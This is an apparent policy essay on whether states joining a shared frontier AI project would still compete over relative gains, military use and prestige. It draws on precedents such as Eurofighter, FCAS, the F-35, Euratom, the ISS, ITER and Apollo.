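| 11 | 13 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | Join |

Grieco's theory does not account for how a state would fare if it stayed out. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, criticises this omission, since a state threatened with destruction will accept an ally that gains far more than it does. Likewise, a country without AGI could be at the mercy of countries that have it, so it might join the project on almost any terms. It would still dislike its partner's larger gain as much as before, so full membership would not show that states had stopped fearing each other's gains.

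In the table's last row, the partner gives the state 1 unit of its gain. That raises the deal's value to the state by 2, because the state gets more and the gap narrows. Grieco notes that European governments did this when they gave Italy and Ireland special subsidies to join the European Monetary System.

Some of what a joint project offers cannot grow in this way. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues in bargaining terms that any good important enough to fight over is divisible, so one side's larger share is the other's loss. That is true of votes and data-centre sites, but members could all benefit at once from new cures or a lower risk of catastrophe.

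### More members, and the threat of force

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that this fear impedes cooperation between two states, but finds that it matters much less when there are more. Suppose the state in the example has eight partners and compares its gain with their average gain. One partner gains 14 and the other seven gain 10, so the average is 10.5. The state now values the deal at 9.75 instead of 8, and joins.

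The average is the right comparison only if the state fears all its partners equally. If it fears only the one that gains 14, the deal is worth 8 again. Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states are central. In a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered another proof that did not depend on them. Even if Snidal is right in general, his exception for central states may apply to a project in which the United States holds 52 per cent of the equity and half the computing capacity.

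Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states fear each other's gains because of their situation, not their preferences. The states in his model care only about their own gains. If they would lose so much in a war that none would start one, a partner's larger gain does no harm, and they can cooperate. If war could be worth starting, a state that accepts the smaller share now may lose much more later.

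Powell's account seems to fit AI better, because it explains how the fear could change as the project advances. War between Canada and the United States is very unlikely, which suggests founders would start with little fear of each other. But a member could use its gains against another without invading. In January 2025 Trump said he might use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. Advanced AI could also make cyberattacks cheaper and harder to trace. The project's success might therefore make members more afraid of each other, just when they most needed to agree to go slowly.

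### What members would have to fear

The most serious fear is that the host state seizes the project. Britain experienced something close to this after the Second World War. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with foreign countries, including Britain. Britain decided the next year to build its own bomb, and tested it in 1952. The United States had shut Britain out with an ordinary law, without using force. Washington's June 2026 order, which cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models, shows that it could do the same with AI.

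Some members could also learn more from the project than others. Much of the skill of training a large model is unwritten, so a country whose engineers worked on the training algorithms would gain far more of it than one whose engineers ran the cooling systems. Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria described a similar problem in business alliances in 1998. If partners can use what they learn for purposes outside the alliance, each tries to learn faster than the other, and whoever finishes first has less reason to keep contributing. A ban on outside frontier training would make such learning less valuable, but only while members expected the ban to last.

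Equal access to the finished models would not bring equal benefits either, because models need chips to run on. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States. Forethought's draft treaty lets members buy frontier chips, but a small country with few data centres would still run far fewer copies of the same model.

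### Split weights, kill switches and votes

MacAskill's main protection against seizure is to split the encrypted weights among the nine founders. This is mathematically possible. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it, while any five learn nothing.

But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor, but researchers with physical access have broken several such protections, and a host state would have physical access. Six founders could also decrypt the weights without American consent and run the model on the half of the computing capacity outside the United States. Washington might reject the arrangement for that reason.

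A host might not need the weights, because it could train a replacement with the machines and contractor's staff on its territory. If the project's training runs were three times as large as those the United States would have managed without it, the American half of the machines could still support a run 1.5 times as large as the country would have managed on its own.

Kill switches would make seizure less attractive. A host could block a remote signal by disconnecting the data centre, so a better design would make the chips stop unless the founders renewed their permission every few weeks. Deciding who may use the switch is harder. If any leader could act alone, each could halt the project to win an argument about money, and a hacker could do the same by breaching any one of nine governments. If six leaders had to agree, the host might finish copying what it wanted before they did.

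Weighted votes can stop the United States from deploying a model over everyone else's objections, but they would not prevent a state from seizing a data centre, since a state willing to do that would also be willing to ignore a vote. They do less for any single member, because the eight other founders would hold less than 2 per cent each on average. The financial gap is smaller than it looks, because members invest in proportion to their equity and so earn the same return on each dollar.

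The strongest deterrent may be the host's existing dependence on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands and South Korea could stop supplying a host that seized the project. But the machines already installed would keep running, so a cutoff would come too late if the host needed only a few more months.

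### ESA's geographical return

The European Space Agency (ESA) has an explicit rule for dividing gains, known as geographical return. The agency calculates a coefficient for each country by dividing its share of the value of contracts by its share of the contributions. A country that pays 20 per cent and wins 16 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8, and the agency tries to keep every member close to 1. Contracts count for more if they involve more interesting technology, so members monitor the technical knowledge their companies gain as well as the revenue.

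The rule causes delays and raises costs, because ESA cannot always choose the best or cheapest supplier. Companies in about a dozen countries built the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in July 2024, four years late. The pandemic and technical problems also delayed it, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from dividing the work. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing the rule out, but in November 2025 members pledged a record €22.1 billion over three years. Worries about defence helped finance ministers justify the pledge, and guaranteed contracts probably did too.

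This would be hard for an AI project to copy. The project could share out data centres, power stations and safety tests among its members, but a single team has to carry out a large training run. A rule that gave more weight to interesting technology would make members compete for places on that team.

### Eurofighter

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter after France left the talks in 1985. France had wanted to lead the design and needed an aircraft that could fly from carriers. The four states divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, which gave each a reason to promise a larger order than it needed. Britain and Germany got 33 per cent each, Italy 21 and Spain 13. When Germany cut its order in the 1990s, the partners had to renegotiate, and Britain's share rose to about 37 per cent while Germany's fell to about 30.

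The four Eurofighter countries divided the work in great detail. Italy makes the left wing, Spain makes the right, and each country has its own final assembly line. The aircraft entered British service in 2003, 54 months late. German reunification, the end of the Cold War and technical problems explain much of the delay, but the four governments also had to agree on every major change.

Partners also kept control over what the others could do with the finished product. For several years Germany blocked a British plan to sell 48 more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia, and gave way only in January 2024. If members of a joint AI project could veto each other's uses of the AI, they would have similar quarrels, probably about much more than exports.

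### The end of the Franco-German fighter

France, Germany and Spain had less success with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter that would fly with drones and share data through a "combat cloud". In June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, France and Germany decided to stop developing the fighter together, eight years after Airbus and the French company Dassault had agreed to work on it. Singsit (2026) puts the programme's cost at $115bn in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*.

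UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* describes the partners' dispute. In 2019 the companies agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the combat cloud. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, insisted on effective control of the fighter, while Airbus and German industry objected to having less say. The two sides also disagreed over who would own the intellectual property.

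This looks like a fear of unequal learning. Dassault had built the Rafale fighter without foreign partners, so it had more to teach than to learn, and a partner it taught could become a competitor. In June Airbus launched its own fighter initiative with seven German companies. Dassault could take this as proof that its fear was justified, although Airbus might not have launched the initiative if the joint project had survived. By then the distrust had also spread to the Eurodrone, another joint programme. *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Trappier accused Airbus of trying to exclude his company from that programme.

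Relative gains do not fully explain the difficulties of FCAS. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear missiles and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither. Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale's successor* counts this among the reasons for the difficulties. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies in November and said governments were not responsible. But governments had set the conflicting requirements, and as a minister he had an interest in defending them. He also said, more usefully, that the partners had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts at the start.

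The break-up is partial. President Macron confirmed in July that work on the joint aircraft and engine had stopped, but work on the combat cloud continues. France began working on its own that month and plans to start developing the operational aircraft in 2029. Germany will decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan or to develop an aircraft with Airbus and other European partners. In October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Germany joint development, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) reports that Airbus is also interested in GCAP. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, worries that German entry could delay the programme unacceptably.

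One project has become at least two, but nobody seems to be racing. France still aims for a first capability in the early 2040s, and the possible Airbus project has a similar date. Both governments want to replace ageing aircraft on time, and neither needs to do so before the other.

### The F-35's source code

The United States is the dominant partner in the F-35 and led its development. Eight other countries helped pay for it, and companies generally competed for the work without guaranteed national shares. The F-35 also ran years late, which suggests that work shares are not the only cause of delays in joint fighter projects.

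Britain contributed about $2 billion to the F-35 programme and expected to learn how the aircraft worked. In 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain it independently. The two governments signed an agreement that December. Three years later an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would get the software's source code. The United States would instead reprogram the aircraft for its partners at its own facilities.

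The United States, the dominant partner in the F-35 programme, expelled Turkey in 2019 after it bought a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkey made parts for the jet and planned to buy 100. When the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early 2025, some Europeans asked whether it could also switch off their F-35s. The American programme office denied that a kill switch existed. But partners still depend on the United States for spare parts and software updates, so it could gradually ground much of their fleet by withholding them.

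None of the other partners left. One possible explanation is Lieshout's theory that states worry less about a far stronger partner than about a near equal, as France and Germany are to each other. A simpler explanation is that nobody else sold the partners a comparable stealth aircraft, so they had little to gain by staying out.

Britain and Italy have also hedged by joining Japan in GCAP, partly to get an aircraft they could modify without American permission. Even within that programme, Italy's defence minister complained in April 2025 that Britain was not sharing its technology fully.

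### Hurrying, holding back and leaving

In these programmes, fear of a partner's gains mostly led members to hold back knowledge and sometimes to leave, but seldom to hurry. A fighter is of little use until it is finished, so a partner gains nothing by completing its wing early. Bargaining over shares usually slowed everyone down.

AI gives members more reason to hurry, because even an unfinished project has usable models and an engineer can apply a new training method at home the following week. A member that expected the project to break up would want to learn quickly and might keep a team at home as a precaution. That member would still count as a competitor in Gan's model. This is only a prediction based on how the technology works.

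A merger would therefore reduce the fear between members' separate laboratories, but part of it would move into the project, where it would probably cause more delay than haste. Haste becomes likely when a member leaves or the host shuts the others out. Britain went from partner to independent nuclear power in six years, helped by what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos. A country that left a joint AI project with trained staff, and perhaps a copy of the weights, would start much closer to the project than any outsider, so the project would have less room for caution.

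## Would a civilian project satisfy states that want military advantage?

States might also not commit fully to a joint project because their armed forces want AI that a civilian laboratory would not supply. Brundage's CERN for AI would permit only civilian uses. MacAskill's draft treaty would guarantee countries in good standing that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty, but it does not ban military use. Under either plan, members' armed forces would still want the best models available.

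### One model for hospitals and armies

Nuclear inspectors can distinguish a power station from a bomb programme partly because ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a weapon. General AI models have no such dividing line. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in the software of an enemy's radar. A developer that makes its model better at programming therefore also makes it better at attacking computers, even if the developer has no military purpose in mind.

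When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not trained the model specifically to attack computers, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the model could sometimes carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Nobody was defending the network, so the test is weak evidence about well-guarded targets.

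Much military work also resembles office work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, February 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Defense Department's uses of Claude, Anthropic's model. Of these, only cyber operations are obviously hostile. A rule against military use would have to control who uses a model and for what, because the same abilities would serve both civilian and military work.

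### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it expand its use of AI in national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used its general AI platform in five months.

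Most of these products started as commercial models. The military versions differ partly in what they refuse to do. Through a public records lawsuit, Biddle found that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (an aligned AI system does what its makers intend). He ordered his staff to put the newest models into service within 30 days of their public release.

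The 30-day rule puts more pressure on the military than on developers. If a joint project released a new model every two years, the Pentagon could still adopt each one within a month. But Hegseth was mainly describing a race to integrate AI into warfare, which militaries can pursue with existing models. His projects include AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to striking targets. Slower frontier development would not stop rival militaries from competing over such systems.

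A joint project would also give the Pentagon fewer suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on any one AI company, and Hegseth credits competition between small teams for America's commercial lead in his memo. The Pentagon could therefore object to a joint project even without a civilian-only rule.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Hegseth's memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can buy detailed records of people's movements without a warrant. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered them too unreliable, but he thought they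 might one day prove critical to national defence and had offered to help make them more reliable.

Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. In late February and early March, he and Trump labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as restricting only the use of Claude directly in defence contracts.

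Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government's conduct contradictory, because Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply the technology only days before he called the company a danger.

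On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Anthropic from defence work by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that its motive did not matter under the second law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The evidence about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, unless he meant only operations that took place.

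The case is not over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The legal writer Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not prove that militaries reject all limits on AI. OpenAI kept its agreement with the Pentagon after saying in March that nobody would use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called such guardrails negotiable. The dispute may have been less about these two uses than about who would have the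 final say, or how publicly Anthropic had resisted.

Either way, the government could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to those suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet in June federal agencies had been asking for Anthropic's Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

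If a joint project absorbed every American developer, the Pentagon would have no domestic alternative. MacAskill's draft treaty would require a two-thirds vote to set limits on how the AI behaves, so other governments could help block a change that Washington wanted. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, American officials could treat those limits as a supply risk even if the other governments meant well, and would then want a national developer in reserve.

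### Civilian bodies and their members' weapons

CERN's twelve founding states agreed in 1953 that it would have "no concern with work for military requirements" and would publish its results. Sharing the project spared each of them the cost of building the largest accelerators alone, and openness gave them little reason to suspect each other's physicists. Among the founders, Britain had tested an atomic bomb the year before, France tested one in 1960, and Sweden and Switzerland studied building bombs but later gave up for reasons unrelated to CERN. The members could accept the ban easily because CERN's particle physics was of little use to weapons designers, whereas frontier AI is very useful to them.

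The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dealt with a technology much closer to weapons. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind much of early European integration, wanted Euratom's members to renounce nuclear weapons. The French government instead assured its parliament in 1956 that the treaty would leave France free to build them. The final treaty gave Euratom's inspectors access to civilian nuclear material in all six member states but exempted material for defence. In April 1958, a few months after Euratom began work, the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a nuclear test, which France carried out in 1960.

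Euratom reduced the fear that a neighbour, especially West Germany, would secretly divert civilian material, but it did not constrain the French weapons programme, which was exempt. Members also preferred their own civilian reactor programmes, and by the late 1960s they could not agree on a long-term research budget for Euratom. A joint AI project that also exempted military work could be left with the less important work.

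Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. The supply agreement between the governments did not set up a joint laboratory. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement had no effective inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

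The Canadian agreement had made plutonium much cheaper and easier for India to produce, but India still had reasons to want a bomb. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb two years later. A state that joined an AI project could likewise accept a peaceful-use clause and later decide that its own military use counted as peaceful.

During the 1980s negotiations over what became the International Space Station, the Pentagon wanted to keep the right to use the station for national security. The European Space Agency, which may work only for peaceful purposes, resisted. In 1988 the partners agreed on a civil station for peaceful purposes, but let each partner decide whether a planned use of the parts it had supplied was peaceful. They kept this rule when Russia joined in 1998.

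The International Space Station agreement let each partner decide whether a use of its own modules was peaceful, so the partners did not have to agree on what "peaceful" meant. They shared the cost of a laboratory that none of them would probably have built at that size alone. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia kept separate military satellites and anti-satellite research. The station's rule worked partly because each partner had its own modules, whereas a single set of model weights can't be divided into national parts.

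### Four ways to handle military use

A joint AI project could copy any of these arrangements, or its members could share its military uses as an alliance.

| Design | What it removes | Who would still race |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on military use | Weapons work inside the project | Members' own military programmes, mainly against non-members |
| Exemption for national programmes | Some duplicated civilian research | Every member that uses the exemption, against its adversaries and possibly other members |
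| Shared military use within an alliance | Some duplicated military systems | The alliance against outsiders |
| Members adapt the common model privately | Competition to train the underlying model | Every member's armed forces, over how they adapt and use it |

A ban on military use would push military work elsewhere. The project could refuse defence contracts and decline to train its models on weapons data, but it would struggle to notice an officer using an ordinary account to write logistics software. The draft treaty that Forethought published restricts only very large training runs, so a member could still legally train a smaller model to recognise tanks or steer drones.

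The effect of a military exemption would depend on what it covered. If it covered frontier training, the United States could move its best developers into a defence programme and leave the project with the rest. In Gan's model, each national programme that chose its own pace would count as a separate developer, so the merger would achieve little. An exemption for small models only would come close to a ban. France was the only Euratom founder to build a bomb, but many more members would probably use an AI exemption, because AI is useful to every army and adapting a model costs far less than building a nuclear arsenal.

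NATO's radar aircraft are a partial precedent for sharing within an alliance. NATO has operated a jointly owned fleet since the early 1980s, which gave smaller members a capability they could not have afforded alone. The United States, Britain and France also bought their own aircraft. In 2011 Germany withdrew its crews from the NATO aircraft over the Mediterranean because it did not want to take part in the Libyan war.

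Armies would also worry that a shared AI could be turned off during a war. Under MacAskill's plan, one leader who opposed a war might be able to use the project's kill switches to turn off the AI another member was using to fight it. An alliance could keep separate military computers without such switches, but the other members would then lose some of their protection against an American takeover.

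Private adaptation is closest to what the Pentagon does now. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon was starting to deploy "military-tuned" versions of frontier models, and Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier company to build custom models for national security customers. Open models make adaptation easier because users can inspect and modify them, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes. No member would need its partners' consent during a war, so this is probably the easiest design to negotiate.

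It may also be the most dangerous of the four. Each army could secretly train the common model further and remove some of its refusals, so the project's safety tests would no longer apply to the system in use. Members would also have to guess how far their partners had got. The race to train the best model would move to the later stages of training, where outsiders see less. The project could limit this by keeping the weights and selling only access, but armies want systems that work on their own classified networks.

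### Would members need less military AI?

The argument for pooling is that states build weapons in response to threats, so if developers merge, members will have less reason to fear each other's AI and will want less military AI of their own. Forethought adds that a multi-state project might gain a longer lead, which could also reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications.

The first argument applies only weakly to an alliance of democracies. MacAskill's nine founders are already allies or close partners, so merging their developers would remove little military threat between them. Their armed forces mostly prepare for war with countries that would be outside the project, such as Russia and North Korea.

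The longer lead might help more, but Washington has not treated its present lead as a reason to relax. In his memo, Hegseth says the United States is ahead of its adversaries in military AI and orders the department to speed up. Another administration might decide differently. Pooling computing power could also extend the lead only modestly. About three quarters of the capacity that Epoch identified in 2025 was already in the United States, so all other countries together could add at most about a third to the US total, and some of that capacity is Chinese. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would contribute more through their control over equipment that China needs to make chips.

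An alliance could still reduce the number of separate programmes. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up under American pressure, while continuing to rely on American protection. A smaller member of an AI alliance might decide that it did not need its own military models. Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons despite American protection, so not every member would make that choice. Adversaries would see the alliance as a single, stronger opponent and could speed up their own programmes in response.

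A joint civilian project could do much more to ease military competition if it included both the United States and China, because each is the other's main military worry in AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could leave both sides unsure who was ahead. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and rapid progress could make a state fear that its rival would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Some analysts think countermeasures would defeat these capabilities, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. If both countries built their systems from the same model, neither would have to fear that the other secretly had a far better one.

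The United States and China could still fear what the other did with a shared model. Hegseth's memo claims that two decades of military and intelligence operations have given America combat data that no other military can replicate. If that is true, the same model might be worth more to the American military than to the Chinese military, and Beijing would have reason to keep some work separate. The two countries would still disagree over Taiwan. Each also has other adversaries, and India or Russia might start a larger programme of its own if the two strongest AI powers combined.

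The International Space Station is the closest precedent for two military rivals sharing advanced technology over many years. The United States and Russia have run it together since 1998 without giving up their nuclear missiles or their military space programmes. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris. AI could be different if sharing a model let each side learn more about the other's forces than sharing a space station does. That would require inspecting how each military used the model, which both would probably resist more than the merger itself.

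## Would countries still compete for prestige inside the project?

Countries that had settled their military differences could still quarrel over credit. Prestige is a country's standing in the eyes of others, so a country gains it only from achievements that others know about. Profit and security don't always require this, since a company can earn money quietly and a secret weapon can still win a war.

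Some governments want to be first, which only one country can be. Others want to belong to the leading group, which several countries can do at once, though membership brings less prestige if every country has it. A joint project could satisfy the wish to belong much more easily than the wish to be first.

Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige*, compares the things governments buy for prestige to luxury goods. Some people want a watch more because it is expensive, and she argues that governments pay for flashy space programmes and unnecessary weapons for a similar reason. If she is right, a country would display less wealth and skill by paying for a ninth of a joint AI system than by building its own, even if the joint system worked better.

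In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Mercer (2017) draws on the Boer War to argue that leaders infer their country's prestige from their own pride or shame instead of studying what other governments think, and that they discount the prestige of other countries. If he is right, spending on prestige would mainly impress the people who spend the money. But this would not weaken the motive, because a leader who feels humiliated may hurry whether or not anyone else has noticed.

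### The race to the Moon

Prestige was almost the only motive for Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, the head of NASA and the US defence secretary recommended missions "aimed mainly at national prestige", accepting that their scientific, commercial or military value might be marginal. President Kennedy looked for the least ambitious feat that would clearly beat the Soviet Union, and NASA told him that only a crewed Moon landing offered a sure chance.

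In a private, taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only the hope of beating the Soviet Union justified Apollo's cost. A $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford had supposedly made America number one in its field, but it didn't impress him because nobody knew anything about it. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project.

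Kennedy's officials studied foreign opinion, which is awkward for Mercer. In October 1961 they circulated polls to a very small group. The polls found that 78 per cent of Britons thought the Soviet Union led in space and 7 per cent thought the United States did. But they do not show that prestige changed any government's behaviour. Kennedy's advisers worried that West Germany and Italy might turn neutral, but both stayed in NATO throughout the years when the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead.

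Prestige also led the Soviet Union to take risks with its crews. In October 1964 it launched three cosmonauts in a modified one-person capsule, before the Americans could launch two. The crew had no room for spacesuits and no way to escape if the rocket failed soon after launch. This was racing in the strict sense, because without a rival the Soviet Union would have had little reason to crowd the capsule.

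The United States lost interest in going to the Moon once it had won the race. Six crews landed between 1969 and 1972, and President Nixon then ended the programme. This suggests that a merger of AI projects could remove the wish to be first, since there would be nobody left to beat. Kennedy proposed a similar merger at the United Nations in September 1963, when he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Congress responded by barring NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent.

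### How a world accelerator became an American one

Physicists came closer to a merger than the space agencies did. *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (Kolb and Hoddeson, 1992) describes a plan, first discussed in the 1950s, for a particle accelerator too expensive for any one nation. American, European, Soviet and Japanese physicists worked on it together in workshops, and by 1979 they had agreed on its size and energy.

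In January 1983 CERN announced that it had found the W boson, a particle that carries the force behind some kinds of radioactivity, and a few months later it found the related Z boson. American physicists had expected to find the W themselves. Crease (2004), in *CERN, the US and the W*, recalls a New York Times headline that read "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". That July a US government advisory panel recommended abandoning ISABELLE, the unfinished American machine meant to find the W, and building a Superconducting Super Collider based on the design for the world accelerator. The European and Japanese planners complained of a "nationalistic approach" and felt that the Americans had taken over their machine.

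Wounded pride was only part of the reason. Leon Lederman, director of the American laboratory Fermilab, had been promoting a giant American machine since July 1982, six months before CERN's announcement, although he too was responding to European plans. Kolb and Hoddeson also blame the slow diplomacy of the joint project. By 1983 American physicists had learned to make the necessary magnets in quantity, and the advisory panel put the cost of the new collider below $2 billion. The plan for a world accelerator had rested on the assumption that no country could pay for it alone, but the Americans now thought they could.

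The projected cost of the US Superconducting Super Collider had passed $8 billion by 1991, exceeding earlier estimates. Riordan (2016) argues in *A bridge too far* that the collider was too large for one nation. He adds that the Reagan administration had launched it to restore American leadership, so other countries could join only as junior partners, and the project never attracted significant foreign money. Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN worked more slowly and brought more than 20 nations into its Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson in 2012.

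The world accelerator failed when its richest member decided that it could proceed alone and take the credit. The United States can already afford to build frontier AI alone, so a joint AI project would start in the position the accelerator reached in 1983. The historian John Krige, whom Crease quotes, is more hopeful. He sees CERN's success as "a precondition for true collaboration" because scientists collaborate seriously only with those they respect as peers. By that standard, an AI project that joined one leading country to eight others far behind it would begin badly.

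### Cadarache or Rokkasho

Countries inside a collaboration have mostly competed over where to build. In the 1960s several CERN members wanted to host its next accelerator. Britain declined to take part in the new laboratory, mainly because of the cost. CERN eventually built the machine beside its existing site, so that no member gained a second laboratory.

The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, had no existing site to extend. By late 2003 they had to choose between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported Europe's site, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. Ministers met near Washington that December but did not agree. In November 2004 the European Union suggested building the reactor with only China and Russia, which the ITER Organization calls "part threat, part actual prospect". All six partners agreed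 on Cadarache on 28 June 2005, just before a G8 summit that the European and Japanese negotiators had been treating as a deadline.

Japan was well compensated for giving up its bid to host ITER. It would bear 10 per cent of the construction cost but receive 20 per cent of the industrial contracts and provide 20 per cent of the scientists, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Europe promised to support a Japanese director-general for ITER and a Japanese site for its planned successor. It also agreed to put €339 million into related projects in Japan, according to Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize*. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* puts this contribution at up to 8 per cent of the construction cost. Together with the 10 per cent of contracts that Europe handed over, Europe gave up the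 equivalent of up to 18 per cent of the construction cost to win the site.

Europe stood to gain more than prestige from hosting. Taipei Times (2005) reports estimates that the host would gain billions of dollars in contracts and up to 100,000 jobs. The post of director-general is the clearest sign of prestige, since it brings a country little money. Japan got the post that November and kept it until 2015. Scientists in both countries also worried that hosting would take money from other fields.

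The siting dispute took 18 months and did not make anyone build faster. ITER now expects to begin research operations in 2034, about two decades later than the partners hoped in 2005, but most of that delay came from the difficulty of building the machine and from dividing its parts among the members.

### Seats, modules and flags

The partners in the International Space Station each have a part of it that is recognisably theirs. Japan has a laboratory called Kibo, Europe has one called Columbus, and Canada built the main robotic arm. Canada is entitled to only 2.3 per cent of the crew time on the non-Russian part of the station, but it has put the arm on its five-dollar note, and a Canadian astronaut, Chris Hadfield, commanded the station in 2013. A small share can evidently bring a country a good deal of prestige if its contribution is easy to see.

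The larger partners have been touchier. When the first crew arrived in November 2000, its American commander asked to use the call sign "Alpha". This drew an objection from the head of the Russian company that built the earlier station Mir. He thought Mir had been first, and suggested "Beta" or "Mir 2". In July 2022 three cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions of Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked Russia. Neither episode interrupted work on the station.

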